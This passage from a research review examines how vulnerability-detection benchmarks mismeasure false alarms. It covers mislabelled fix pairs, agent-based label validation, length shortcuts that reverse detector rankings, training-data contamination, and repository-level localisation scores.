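A false alarm rate measured on pairs is therefore a poor estimate of the rate a user would see when auditing a whole project, where very few functions have recently been repaired. Pinzger and colleagues estimated that if 3% of a project's functions were vulnerable, only about 5% of the functions that Opus 5.5 flagged would be vulnerable. This assumes that it would flag 54% of ordinary clean functions, as it did with fixed ones. If it flagged ordinary functions a thirteenth as often as fixed ones, in line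 with the small models, about 40% of the flagged functions would be vulnerable. Pinzger and colleagues plan to test their system on ordinary functions, which would show which figure is closer.

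## Whether the fixed version is really clean

Counting false alarms with fix pairs assumes that the older function contains the flaw and that the repair removed it. Researchers have tested these assumptions by reading the code and by attacking it, and found enough labeling errors to change detectors' scores.

### Functions wrongly labelled vulnerable

In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024), Risse, Liu and Böhme drew 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three popular datasets, BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. Two security researchers studied each function independently, along with the commit that supposedly repaired it and the CVE report if there was one. They counted a function as vulnerable only if it was the source of a flaw that the commit fixed. They agreed on 82% of the functions and settled the rest by discussion.

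Only 39 functions from BigVul, 47 from Devign and 65 from DiverseVul passed. The researchers could not decide on three Devign functions. The table lists their reasons for rejecting the others.

| Why the label was wrong | BigVul | Devign | DiverseVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commit was not the repair of a vulnerability | 13 | 27 | 1 |
| The function changed only because of a repair elsewhere | 29 | 19 | 23 |
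| The commit also contained unrelated edits | 19 | 4 | 11 |
| Total | 61 | 50 | 35 |

Devign has the most wrong commits because its makers found commits only by searching their messages for security-related words. The second problem occurs when a repair affects several functions. To fix a buffer overflow, for example, a developer may add a size parameter to one function and then need to edit every function that calls it. All three datasets label the callers vulnerable too. Unrelated edits include deleted spaces and new comments.

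Even careful readers can disagree about which function to blame. Risse and colleagues cite research that found the patch and the failing code in different functions for about a quarter of vulnerabilities. When a missing check could have gone in either a function or its caller, they blamed only the called function. In an earlier audit, Risse and Böhme found real vulnerabilities in 68 of 100 functions from Devign, compared with 47 in the later audit. Chance alone is unlikely to explain that gap, so the two audits probably applied different standards.

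Many functions also can't be judged in isolation. All 151 truly vulnerable functions were vulnerable only because of something outside them, usually the values callers passed in or the behaviour of other functions. One function, from the machine-learning library TensorFlow Lite, divides by a number its caller supplies and crashes if that number is zero. Someone who sees only this function can't tell whether any caller passes zero.

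Whether a function labelled clean is vulnerable can also depend on the program around it. Risse and colleagues examined 90 such functions and could imagine a surrounding program that would make the function vulnerable for 82 of them. A detector that sees only one function may therefore be right that it would crash on a null pointer, even if that can't happen in the actual program.

### What a wrong label does to a pair

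If the older function never had the flaw, neither version has it. A detector that flags neither version is then correct on both, but the scorer records a miss. If the detector flags only the older version, it has raised a false alarm, but the scorer counts this as correctly telling the two apart.

In an invented example, 40 of 100 pairs have this problem, and all the fixed versions are clean. A detector finds every real flaw and also flags 30% of clean functions. It therefore flags 72 of the older versions (the 60 flawed ones and 12 of the 40 clean ones) and 30 of the fixed versions. The scorer records 72% recall, 30 false alarms and 71% precision. The true figures are 100% recall, 42 false alarms and 59% precision.

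The false positive rate is still 30%, because it depends only on the fixed versions. But it may no longer measure how the detector handles repaired code. If the commit only changed the spacing of a harmless function, the "fixed" version is ordinary clean code, which detectors are usually less likely to flag. If researchers picked the wrong commit, both versions may contain a real flaw, and a correct alarm on the later one would count as false.

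### Flaws in patched programs

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence about the fixed versions. It is a benchmark of 1,507 past vulnerabilities in 188 software projects. An AI agent receives the old code and a short description of the flaw, and must write an input that crashes the old version but not the patched one. Sanitizers check for memory errors during the runs.

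The agents nevertheless produced 759 inputs that crashed patched programs across 60 projects. Wang and colleagues compared these crashes with the original ones and inspected the close matches by hand. In 18 cases the developers' repair was incomplete.

One incomplete fix was in GDAL, a library for geographic data. GDAL uses another library to read JPEG images but had not supplied all the error-handling functions that library requires, so a corrupted image could make the program call a null function pointer. The developers needed three commits to fix this. The benchmark's patched version was the code after the first commit, and an agent made it crash at the same place.

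Wang and colleagues also ran the 759 inputs on the newest version of each program. Thirty-five still caused crashes, which the researchers traced to nine previously unknown vulnerabilities that had been present for at least 969 days on average. The paper's introduction gives slightly different totals of 17 incomplete patches and 10 unknown vulnerabilities. The paper's figure of 34 unknown vulnerabilities includes 25 from a separate search, in which agents looked for any flaw in the latest versions of 431 projects. Most of the other crashes on patched programs presumably came from flaws that developers have since removed.

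To correct the benchmark, the researchers replaced the patched version in each of the 18 cases with the first version that fully fixed the flaw. This corrects a label only where an agent happened to break the repair. The 18 cases are 1.2% of the benchmark, but the true share of incomplete repairs is probably higher, because no model in the study succeeded on more than 22% of the tasks it tried. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 63.3% of similar tasks in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, so current agents would probably expose more of them. The correction also doesn't remove any unrelated flaws in the patched programs.

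Later patches provide another estimate of how often fixed versions are still flawed. *Beyond the Diff* (Ouchebara and Dupont, 2026) presents VulSpot, a dataset of 503,332 functions in 21 languages. In its C and C++ pairs, 9% of the functions labeled clean are fixed versions that the patch for a later CVE changed again, much as happened to `am_check_url`. Across all languages, the figure is 7%. The count may include some clean functions, since a patch can also change harmless code, and it misses flaws that nobody has reported yet.

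Some fixed functions are later patched again, but too few to explain most alarms on fixed functions. Pinzger and colleagues' Claude Opus 5.5 agents flagged 54% of the fixed functions they were given. If PrimeVul's pairs resemble VulSpot's, functions that developers later patched again could account for at most about nine of those 54 percentage points. Unreported flaws could account for more, but finding out requires examining the alarms. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) checked 240 alarms on patched files by hand. They found that 181 (75%) were false and the rest described real defects unrelated to the repaired flaw.

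### Running the same attack on both versions

VulValidate, the system that Zhang and Chen used on the zstd compression library, tests labels by running the code. Its agent, Claude Opus 5, rebuilds a project as it stood just before and just after the fix. It studies the patch and records the suspected cause, the conditions an attacker would need, an entry point into the program and an oracle that could detect the failure.

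The agent then attacks the older version and adjusts its approach after each failed attempt. If the function never ran, the agent tries another route into the program. If the function ran but the disputed line did not, it changes the input or the program's state. If the line ran but the oracle could not have detected the problem, the agent chooses a different tool.

A crash can also be misleading. In the zstd case, the agent's first attempt triggered the sanitizer, but the faulty write was in the agent's own test code, and none of the library's code had run. The agent produced a genuine crash two rounds later and kept the first attempt on record, marked as superseded.

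Once an input triggers a failure, the agent runs it on both versions with the same test program, build settings, time limits and oracle, so that the source code is the only intended difference. It also compares hashes of the two compiled programs to check that they differ. If only the older version fails, the repair changed the relevant behaviour. When a repair touches several functions, the agent must still trace the failure to a particular labelled function. In zstd, another labelled function called the faulty one, but the call alone did not show that the caller was also at fault.

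Zhang and Chen then apply different rules to different outcomes:

- *Confirmed*: an input causes a real failure, and the evidence traces it to the labelled function.
- *Label correction*: an attack finds no such failure, and the agent meets the strict requirements for a negative described earlier.
- *Attacked but undecided*: the attack ran, but the evidence supports neither conclusion.
- *Not successfully measured*: the agent could not get a usable run, for example because the old program would not build.

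A failed attack never clears a function by itself, and neither does finding that both versions behave alike.

| Outcome | BigVul | PrimeVul | DiverseVul | All 35,849 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 40.5% | 92.2% | 55.7% | 57.2% |
| Label correction | 43.4% | 1.4% | 10.6% | 19.0% |
| Attacked but undecided | 13.6% | 6.2% | 32.3% | 22.3% |
| Not successfully measured | 2.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 1.5% |

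PrimeVul's strict labelling rules appear to work well, since the agent confirmed more than nine in ten of its vulnerable labels. For the many studies that use PrimeVul's pairs, this is reassuring only about the version before the repair. A function counts as confirmed even if its flaw is not the one in the CVE or is still there after the repair.

### Human checks on the agent

Zhang and Chen reviewed 581 of the agent's decisions without seeing what it had decided. Each judged every case alone before they agreed on a verdict. They supported 273 of 300 confirmations (91%) and nearly all the label corrections. They had helped write the criteria, so they may have been more inclined than outsiders to accept evidence that met them.

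The agent's errors show how easily a clean label can be wrong. It cleared one DiverseVul function in which the reviewers found an overflow both before and after the repair. Anyone using that pair to count false alarms would have marked a correct report on the fixed version as false. In another case, BigVul stored only 23 lines of a 129-line function. Those lines ran without any problem because the invalid memory access was in the missing part.

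The agent's decisions also matched Risse and colleagues' hand labels on 71 of 92 BigVul functions and 68 of 87 DiverseVul functions, counting only functions where both had reached a decision. Cohen's kappa on BigVul was 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two teams of human auditors had the same kappa when they labelled 70 of those functions.

In 17 of the 21 disagreements on BigVul, the agent had confirmed a flaw in a function that Risse and colleagues considered secure. They had blamed a different function in seven of these cases, and in the other ten they thought the commit was not a security repair. Both sides could be right, because the agent looked for any real defect in the function, whereas the human auditors looked for the flaw that the commit repaired. The auditors' criterion matters more for a fix pair, because a defect that the commit did not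 address may well remain in the version labelled clean.

### Detector scores with corrected labels

Zhang and Chen next measured how much the wrong labels had affected detectors' scores. They retested five older detectors, trained on the original labels, against corrected ones. They also removed undecided functions and duplicates from the test data. F-scores fell for all five, by 4 to 27 percentage points on BigVul and 5 to 9 on DiverseVul.

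The results of LineVul, a small language model trained to spot vulnerable functions, show where the extra false alarms came from. The table gives those for BigVul. The false positive rates are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Training labels | Test data | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 91% | 81% | 0.5% |
| Original | Corrected | 47% | 82% | 2.7% |
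| Original | Corrected, without the relabelled functions | 76% | 82% | 0.8% |
| Corrected | Corrected | 67% | 66% | 1.0% |

LineVul's false positive rate was more than five times as high with corrected labels as with the original ones. Most of the increase disappears when the relabelled functions are left out. LineVul flagged these functions in both cases, but with the original labels its false alarms were counted as correct. It had probably learned to flag such functions from similar errors in its training data.

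After training on corrected labels, LineVul raised fewer false alarms but also found fewer flaws. Four of the five detectors had higher F-scores after retraining on each dataset, although Zhang and Chen trained each one only once. On BigVul, three of the four gains became losses when they left out the relabelled functions. Much of the benefit therefore came from no longer flagging functions like those, rather than from generally better detection.

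### Graded labels and untouched functions

Attacking every function is expensive. The VulValidate audit took about 20 minutes of agent time per function and cost $60,000 in total. Ouchebara and Dupont use simple rules instead to grade how likely each vulnerable label is to be right:

- *High confidence*: the commit changed no other function, or the CVE description names this one.
- *Medium confidence*: the commit changed several files, but this was the only function it changed in its file.
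- *Low confidence*: the commit changed several functions in the file, and the developer's message names this one.

In VulSpot's full C and C++ collection, 81% of vulnerable labels are graded high-confidence, 17% medium and 3% low. The criteria for the high grade closely resemble PrimeVul's rules, which held up well when challenged. But Ouchebara and Dupont have not yet checked the grades by hand, and they note that even a commit that changes a single function may be only a partial fix.

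They also record why each clean function counts as clean. Only 6% of the clean C and C++ functions are fixed versions, while 93% are functions that the repair left unchanged in the same files. Researchers have assumed that these unchanged functions are safe, but Ouchebara and Dupont warn that the functions may contain unknown vulnerabilities.

Hidden flaws distort the scores of good auditors most, as old bugs in a host program do. Suppose 100 of 10,000 untouched functions contain unknown flaws. An auditor that found all 100 and also flagged 50 sound functions would appear to have raised 150 false alarms, three times the true number. An auditor that flagged 2,000 functions at random would appear to have raised 2,000 false alarms, when the true number was about 1,980.

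Some functions labelled clean have the same code as functions labelled vulnerable. Zhang and Chen compared functions across their three datasets, ignoring comments and spacing, and found that 2,707 of the 25,807 different functions labelled vulnerable (10.5%) also appeared with a clean label. VulSpot has a flag for such conflicts. According to Ouchebara and Dupont, these conflicts typically arise because developers later undid a fix or because someone had copied the vulnerable function elsewhere without fixing it.

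### How much the checks establish

These checks are better evidence that the old version is vulnerable than that the fixed version is clean. If an input that crashed the old code does not crash the new code, the repair stopped that one attack, but another might still succeed, as in GDAL.

Zhang and Chen did not apply their strict test for clean code to the functions that the datasets already labelled clean. Their corrected release has 521,701 clean functions, of which at most about 6,800, or 1.3%, were labelled clean because they withstood an attack. Most of the others kept their original labels, and the researchers acknowledge that errors in those labels may affect measured precision. The agent plans each attack from a patch, so it could not attack functions that have none in the same way.

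If a detector reports the repaired flaw again in the fixed version, it is reasonable to count that report as a false alarm. The developer intended to remove the flaw, and in the best cases the original attack fails when replayed and no later repairs were made. There is no comparable evidence that reports of other flaws in the fixed version are false.

The Opus 5.5 agents' false positive rate on PrimeVul was therefore 54% if all their alarms on fixed functions were wrong, but at most about 25% if their alarms about flaws other than the repaired one were all correct.

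## Cues that separate the versions without being the flaw

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in a dataset without being the flaw, such as the odd guards around LAVA's injected bugs. Fix pairs have subtler shortcuts, because a repair changes more than whether the code is vulnerable. It usually adds lines, for example. Cichoń and Dmitruk found that the fixed version was longer in 87.5% of the pairs in their largest test, so someone who saw both versions could usually pick out the vulnerable one by choosing the shorter.

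An auditor normally sees one version at a time, so it can't compare the two. But it may have learned from other code how long vulnerable functions tend to be, and that cue suggests that the wrong version is vulnerable.

### How length misleads a detector

In *Mitigating fix reversal*, Bian, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted PrimeVul's training functions into five groups by length in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads. Only 0.27% of the shortest functions (fewer than 80 tokens) were labelled vulnerable, compared with 9.38% of the longest (more than 660 tokens). Yet the fixed version was longer than the vulnerable one in 81.1% of the fix pairs.

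Length helps distinguish vulnerable functions from unrelated clean ones, but it is misleading in comparisons between a vulnerable function and its patched version. A detector that has learned to associate longer functions with vulnerabilities will rate a function as more suspicious after someone adds the missing check. Bian and colleagues call this fix reversal.

One of their examples is a function in the SerenityOS operating system that reads ZIP archives. The old version did not check the lengths of two fields, including the file name, so it could read past the end of a buffer. The repaired version added those checks. After training on PrimeVul, CodeBERT flagged the repaired version but not the old one. The researchers then inserted wordless comments into the old version, matching the length of the added checks. The comments changed neither the flaw nor the program's behavior, but they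 raised CodeBERT's score above the alarm threshold.

This problem doesn't show up in ordinary test scores. Bian and colleagues tried a rule that ranks functions by length alone. Given a random vulnerable function and a random clean one from the test set, the rule ranks the vulnerable one higher 81% of the time, compared with 84% for CodeBERT. When the researchers compared only functions of nearly equal length, CodeBERT's figure fell to 67%.

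### PairRank

To measure fix reversal, Bian and colleagues use the score a detector gives each function, which is its estimated probability that the function is vulnerable. PairRank is the share of pairs in which the vulnerable version gets the higher score, with ties counting half. In an invented example, a detector scores four pairs:

| Pair | Vulnerable version | Fixed version | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
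| A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.20 | ½ |

The detector scores 1.5 out of 4, a PairRank of 37.5%. A detector that ignored the code would average 50%, so a lower figure means the detector ranks more pairs backwards than correctly.

PairRank does not measure the false alarm rate. If this detector raises an alarm at any score above 0.5, it flags the fixed versions in A and C, so its false positive rate on repaired code is 50%. Its discrimination rate is zero, yet PairRank gives it full credit for pair A, where it flagged both versions.

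On PrimeVul's 564 test pairs, ranking by length alone gives a PairRank of 13.6%, because the fixed version is shorter in only 64 pairs and equally long in 25. Four detectors built on small language models scored between 41.9% and 45.6%. They must be using something besides length, but all four still ranked more pairs backwards than correctly. CodeBERT did worst on the repairs that added most:

| Effect of the repair on length | Pairs | CodeBERT's PairRank |
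|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 64 | 50.8% |
| Up to 2% longer | 176 | 48.9% |
| 2% to 5% longer | 89 | 43.8% |
| 5% to 15% longer | 119 | 34.9% |
| More than 15% longer | 91 | 25.8% |

### Separating length from content

Large repairs differ from small ones in content as well as length, so this pattern does not prove that length causes the reversals. Bian and colleagues therefore ran two controlled tests on 133 pairs in which the fixed version was longer. They inserted comments into the vulnerable version where the repair would go. The comments were real sentences from unrelated functions, excluding any that mentioned subjects such as checks, errors or safety.

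The first test added comments to the vulnerable version until it was longer than the fixed one by as much as it had originally been shorter. CodeBERT's PairRank rose from 12% to 91%. UniXcoder, the least affected of the four detectors, went from 28% to 59%. When the same comments were added to both versions, which kept the original difference in length, every detector's PairRank was 33% or below.

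In the second test, the researchers stopped when the two versions were equally long, so length could no longer affect the ranking. CodeBERT then ranked 83% of pairs correctly and CodeT5 77%, while GraphCodeBERT (56%) and UniXcoder (49%) did about as well as guessing.

Length explains much of the reversal, but the detectors also react to what the added text contains. CodeBERT ranked 28% of the equal-length pairs correctly when the comments contained only hyphens, and 51% when a language model wrote them. Some of CodeBERT's 83% may come from the wording of the comments rather than recognition of the flaw.

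### A partial remedy

Bian and colleagues propose a training method called CFVul, which changes a detector in three ways. First, the detector reads the whole function in overlapping pieces. CodeBERT normally reads only the first 510 tokens, and in vulnerable training functions of more than 4,000 tokens, 79% of the repairs lay entirely beyond that point, so in those cases the detector saw the same text before and after the repair. Second, training penalises the detector when it scores a fixed version above its vulnerable counterpart. Third, when the detector judges a new function, CFVul replaces the function's actual length with each of a set of reference lengths and averages the scores.

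With CFVul, CodeBERT's PairRank rose from 41.9% to 59.4% overall, and from 25.8% to 48.4% where repairs lengthened the code by more than 15%. When the researchers gave the same trained detector the actual lengths, its PairRank was only 39.4%.

The gain comes mostly from removing a bias. The new detector was no better than the old one at ranking unrelated functions of similar length, and its recall on the full test set fell from 30% to 21%. Bian and colleagues also did not test changes that look like repairs but leave the flaw in place, so a detector that counted any added check as a repair might also score well.

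Length also affects which clean functions raise alarms. Among PrimeVul's clean test functions, CodeBERT's scores rose with length (a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match). With a single threshold set to flag 1% of clean functions, 76% of CFVul's alarms were on functions in the longest group. Separate thresholds for each length group cut that to 24%. An evaluator could therefore learn little about long functions from a low false positive rate on short ones.

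Not every dataset produces fix reversal. On BigVul, ordinary CodeBERT had a PairRank of 60.2%, and it did best on the repairs that added the most code. The longest functions in BigVul are only about six times as likely to be vulnerable as the shortest, compared with 34 times in PrimeVul. The researchers' BigVul training set also included the fixed versions of 98% of its vulnerable functions as clean examples. When they removed those versions and strengthened the link between length and vulnerability, PairRank fell to 45.3%.

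In the original BigVul data, 59% of the functions that security commits changed had spaces at the ends of lines, compared with 2.3% of unchanged functions. A detector could have scored well by looking for those spaces, so Bian and colleagues removed them before training.

### Evidence on larger models

All the detectors in that study were small classifiers trained on labelled functions. A large model that is only prompted has not had that training, so it may not have learned that long functions tend to be the vulnerable ones.

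The large models that Cichoń and Dmitruk tested rarely reversed pairs, because they mostly gave both versions the same verdict. The researchers also measured something close to PairRank for six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They asked each model whether each function was vulnerable and compared the probability of a "yes" for the two versions. The vulnerable version ranked higher in 45% to 55% of pairs, so the repairs had little consistent effect on that probability.

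Cichoń and Dmitruk trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to pick out the vulnerable version of the code. On pairs of nearly equal length, the typical probe ranked 78% correctly, against 64% for a classifier based on word frequencies. But on 125 pairs where the repair had removed code, the typical probe ranked only 55% correctly. The probes had apparently learned another shortcut, recognising the kind of code that patches add.

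*LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (2025) compared language models with a classifier that received only code metrics, which are simple numbers computed from a function's syntax, and found no significant difference in performance. The paper concluded that the models rely on basic statistical properties equivalent to those metrics.

### Patched code and unrelated code

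Length is only one cue that can separate vulnerable functions from ordinary ones. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, tested for such cues in general by comparing two datasets that differ only in their clean code. Both datasets in their evaluation, TrapEval, contain the same 24,747 vulnerable functions. The paired dataset adds 19,418 patched versions of those functions, and the unpaired one adds 19,418 unrelated normal functions.

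The unpaired dataset is an easier test. If the vulnerable function parses network packets and the normal one returns a setting, a model can tell them apart by what they do, without finding any flaw. It can't do this with a vulnerable function and its patched version, because both perform the same task.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five open models with roughly seven or eight billion parameters. They trained one copy of each to give only a verdict and another to reason first, using example explanations from a stronger model that was given the correct labels. The table shows the false positive rates of the models trained on the unpaired dataset.

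| Model | Verdict only: unrelated code | Verdict only: patched code | With reasoning: unrelated code | With reasoning: patched code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23% | 94% | 27% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 22% | 94% | 25% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 94% | 30% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 30% | 95% | 21% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25% | 95% | 25% | 54% |

The verdict-only models had F-scores of 78% to 84% on the unpaired test and about 73% on the paired test, roughly what a detector would score by flagging every function.

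The rates near 95% probably overstate the problem. The verdict-only models found 80% to 85% of the vulnerable functions in the unpaired test and about 97% in the paired one. Recall would have been the same if both tests had used the same vulnerable functions. The researchers probably split the two datasets separately and so left many of the paired test's vulnerable functions in the unpaired training data. A model that had memorised a vulnerable function would be likely to flag its nearly identical repair.

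The models that reasoned first give better evidence. Their recall differed by less than three points between the tests, yet they flagged patched code about twice as often as unrelated code. They also missed more vulnerable functions, finding only 46% to 69% of them in the paired test.

Verdict-only models trained on the paired dataset still flagged 46% to 68% of patched functions. They also flagged 63% to 83% of unrelated normal functions, far more than the models trained on such functions did. A model could therefore do better on repairs while raising many more false alarms on ordinary code.

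Huang and colleagues used another language model to identify why the reasoning models had failed. For Qwen2.5-Coder on patched code, it attributed 32% of the false alarms to misreading the order in which code runs and 18% to mistaken beliefs about library functions. The same errors accounted for only 6% and 5% of the misses. These categories depend on that model's judgement, but either error could lead a model to overlook a working safety check.

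### Code that a model has already seen

A model's training data may contain a vulnerable function, its repair, the CVE description and even the benchmark's answers, a problem researchers call contamination. A model that remembers a known vulnerability can flag it without analyzing the code, which raises recall. If the model remembers the repair, it may also clear the fixed version without analysis. If it remembers only that the function was once vulnerable, it may flag both versions, causing a false alarm on the fixed one.

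*Chasing Shadows* (2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security and found that 47 of them (65%) had, or probably had, leaked test data. For 27 of these, the reviewers had no direct evidence but judged leakage likely, for instance because the test data was public before the model's training ended. They also found 22 papers in which models had learned, or probably had learned, irrelevant features. Only two of those papers discussed the problem.

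Korda and Evron cite an analysis of software engineering benchmarks in which pass rates were up to 4.9 times as high on leaked cases as on others. The difference may be smaller for judging fix pairs than for those programming tasks.

*RealVuln* (2026), a benchmark of 26 public Python projects, includes 120 "false-positive traps", pieces of safe code that a scanner might wrongly report. The paper argues that remembering that a file contains vulnerabilities does not help a scanner avoid the traps in the same file. This is true if the model remembers nothing more specific, but a model that remembered exactly which lines were vulnerable could report only those and avoid every trap without understanding the safe code.

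### Comparing altered code with its original

A model that has memorized the host program or can look it up may detect what an injected bug changed without determining why the change is dangerous.

*AttackonCTF* (Rostami, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studies this in HackTheSilicon, a series of hardware security competitions that the researchers help run. The organisers add vulnerabilities to open-source chip designs, and contestants try to find them. Contestants have always been able to compare the altered design with the original, so the organisers require a detailed report on each flaw, with a working exploit. The researchers worry that language models can now turn a list of differences into a convincing report.

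Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were tested on 50 flaws injected into OpenTitan, a design for a security chip. The models found 83% of the flaws when given only the differences between the altered and original code. In three other setups, they received the complete altered code and related material that a search system retrieved from the original project, and they found 75% to 77% of the flaws. One of these setups also included the project's development history, and another included descriptions of common weaknesses.

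The researchers then had a language model rewrite parts of the designs without changing their behaviour. It renamed signals, reorganised the logic and added harmless differences from the original. A formal tool checked that each rewritten design was equivalent to the one before, which is stronger evidence of equivalence than passing tests. The table shows the results for two setups with the rewriting applied in full. The paper calls the second measure "accuracy", but defines it as precision.

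| | Differences only: before | Differences only: after | Retrieved code and weakness descriptions: before | Retrieved code and weakness descriptions: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 83.3% | 54.3% | 77.1% | 48.9% |
| Precision | 67.2% | 15.5% | 69.2% | 15.3% |

Assuming each correct report concerned a different flaw, false reports rose from about 20 to nearly 150 in the first setup and from about 17 to 135 in the second. Rewriting only a tenth as much still cut precision roughly in half.

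Rostami and colleagues conclude that the models were comparing code instead of analysing its security. In the first setup, the models could do little else, since they saw only a list of differences, which the rewriting had filled with harmless ones. The second setup is more informative because the models had the complete altered code and could have analysed it directly. Precision fell by a similar amount, which suggests that the models treated differences from the retrieved original as suspicious.

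But the rewriting could also have caused false alarms by confusing even a model that made no comparison, since the researchers designed it to scatter the clues to each flaw and mislead the models. They did not test the models without reference code, so their results cannot separate these explanations. For the same reason, the study does not establish whether a model can spot injected flaws by remembering the original code from its training. The models still found about half the flaws after full rewriting, so they were probably doing some real analysis.

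### Vulnerabilities published after training

The usual check for memorisation is to test a model on vulnerabilities published after its training data ends. Random splits are not enough. According to *From Lab to Reality* (2025), keeping each project entirely in the training or test data is not enough either, because an old project may contain flaws that people knew about when the model was trained. For each model, *JavaVulBench* (2026) labels a test case "risky" if the CVE came out before the model's training cutoff and "clean" if it came out later.

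Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, used 417 fix pairs from the Linux kernel, 314 from 2024 or earlier and 103 from 2025. They tested eight language models as released and 15 fine-tuned versions, and found that contamination gave no measurable advantage. In 84% of the cases where a pair shared a CVE with a fine-tuning dataset, they found nothing useful for the model to have memorised, for example because the dataset did not include the vulnerable function.

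The best detection score was 52.1%, while guessing would give 50%. Some models flagged nearly everything and others almost nothing, and these tendencies were similar on old and new cases. Memory therefore does not explain the poor results. But because these models did so badly even on old cases, we can't learn from them how much memory might help a better model.

Other tests on recent vulnerabilities also suggest that memorisation is not the whole explanation. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) examined the explanations that models gave for their verdicts and found no significant difference in the rate of reasoning errors when it added CVEs from after the models' training. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities* (2025) tested GPT-4 on vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025 and concluded that the model still had real predictive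 power. Memorisation could still have raised GPT-4's scores on older cases.

Comparing old and new cases is also difficult because they may differ in more than whether a model has seen them. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026), a review, describes a study of models that rank vulnerabilities by urgency, in which performance could be higher on cases from after the training cutoff. Memorisation cannot explain that result. If newer cases are easier, the comparison can hide a real benefit from memorisation on older ones.

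Testing on pairs from recent CVEs keeps a model from remembering the answer, but one version may still be more familiar than the other, and that difference could act as a cue. The vulnerable version was usually public, often for years, before anyone reported the flaw, so a model may have read it in training as ordinary code, while the repaired version is likely to be unfamiliar.

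## False alarms by agents that search whole repositories

In most of the tests described so far, a detector judged whether a single function was vulnerable. An agent that audits a project usually starts with the whole repository and chooses where to look and how many flaws to report.

This freedom makes false alarms harder to count. When a detector judges single functions, each clean function is one negative case. In a repository, the evaluator could count each function, each file or the whole repository as a case, and the choice can make the same auditor look good or bad. Suppose an auditor flags one in 10,000 clean functions, so its specificity on functions is 99.99%. If its errors are independent, it has about a 37% chance of raising no false alarms in a project of 10,000 clean functions, so its specificity would be about 37% if each such project counted as one case.

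Counting by repository also hides the number of reports. An auditor that files one wrong report and an auditor that files fifty both fail the case, although fifty wrong reports waste far more of the developers' time. An auditor may also correctly report more uncatalogued flaws when there is more code to search.

### How VLoc Bench works

In *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) extended fix pairs from functions to whole repositories. Their benchmark, VLoc Bench, has 500 tasks from 290 open-source projects and covers 147 types of weakness. Each task is based on a public GitHub security advisory and consists of two snapshots of the repository, taken just before and just after the fix.

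The agent receives the standard description of one type of weakness, such as cross-site scripting, and a terminal in which it can list, search and read files but not change or run them. It does not get the CVE, the advisory or any hint about which snapshot it has. After at most 15 commands, it should either submit a list of files that appear to contain the weakness or report that it found none.

On the older snapshot, the evaluators compare the agent's list with the files that the fix changed, excluding tests and documentation. Precision is the share of the named files that the fix changed, and recall is the share of the changed files that the agent named. If a fix changed three files and the agent names two, one of them correct, its precision is 50%, its recall is 33% and its F-score is 0.4. The localisation score is the average F-score over all 500 tasks, with a zero for any task where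 the agent names no file.

The agent passes on the fixed snapshot only if it names no file. Its specificity is the share of these tasks it passes, with each repository counted as one case.

In one task, the flaw was in a single file, `index.js`, of the small library serialize-javascript. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 listed the repository's files, read `index.js` in sections, searched for the code that neutralises dangerous characters, then submitted that file and got a perfect score.

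The best system had a localisation score of only 0.229, and in 38.4% of tasks no model identified a correct file. The average score fell from 0.598 in repositories under 100 kilobytes to 0.058 in those over 10 megabytes.

The answer key is also imperfect because a security commit often changes code that never contained the flaw, as Risse and colleagues found when they audited function labels. At least half of VLoc Bench's fixes changed three or more files, and about 15% changed ten or more. Some of the files counted as agents' misses may therefore have been harmless.

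### High specificity from silence

Priyanshu and colleagues tested 27 language models and four static analysers. The table shows results for some of them. CodeQL and Semgrep are static analysers, and Antares-3B is a small model that the same team had trained to locate vulnerabilities.

| Auditor | Localisation score before the fix | Specificity after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 0.229 | 27.9% |
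| Antares-3B | 0.223 | 3.4% |
| GPT-5.5, default effort | 0.221 | 19.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.186 | 58.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.152 | 32.9% |
| Semgrep | 0.086 | 91.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.048 | 74.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.024 | 86.8% |
| CodeQL | 0.023 | 98.8% |
| Granite-4.0-1B | 0.000 | 100% |

Granite-4.0-1B, a small model from IBM, had perfect specificity but never located a flaw. A program that always answered "no vulnerability found" would get the same two scores. An evaluator who looked only at specificity would rank Granite first and GPT-5.5 near the bottom.

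The absence of a report on fixed code is informative only if the auditor reports the flaw when it is present. For ten of the models, Priyanshu and colleagues classified how runs on the older snapshots ended, so we can compare how often each model named no file before and after the fix.

| Model | Named no file before the fix | Named no file after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.1% | 74.5% |
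| Qwen3.5-122B | 70.2% | 75.0% |
| CodeScout-14B | 58.9% | 56.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 29.4% | 58.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.1% | 32.9% |
| Antares-3B | 2.4% | 3.4% |

For six of these seven models, the fix made a difference of less than six percentage points. Their specificity mostly reflects how often they name any file. GPT-5.5 named no file in 15.8% of snapshots from before the fix. For snapshots from after the fix, the figure was 19.2% at default effort and 27.9% at the highest, but the classification does not separate the two settings.

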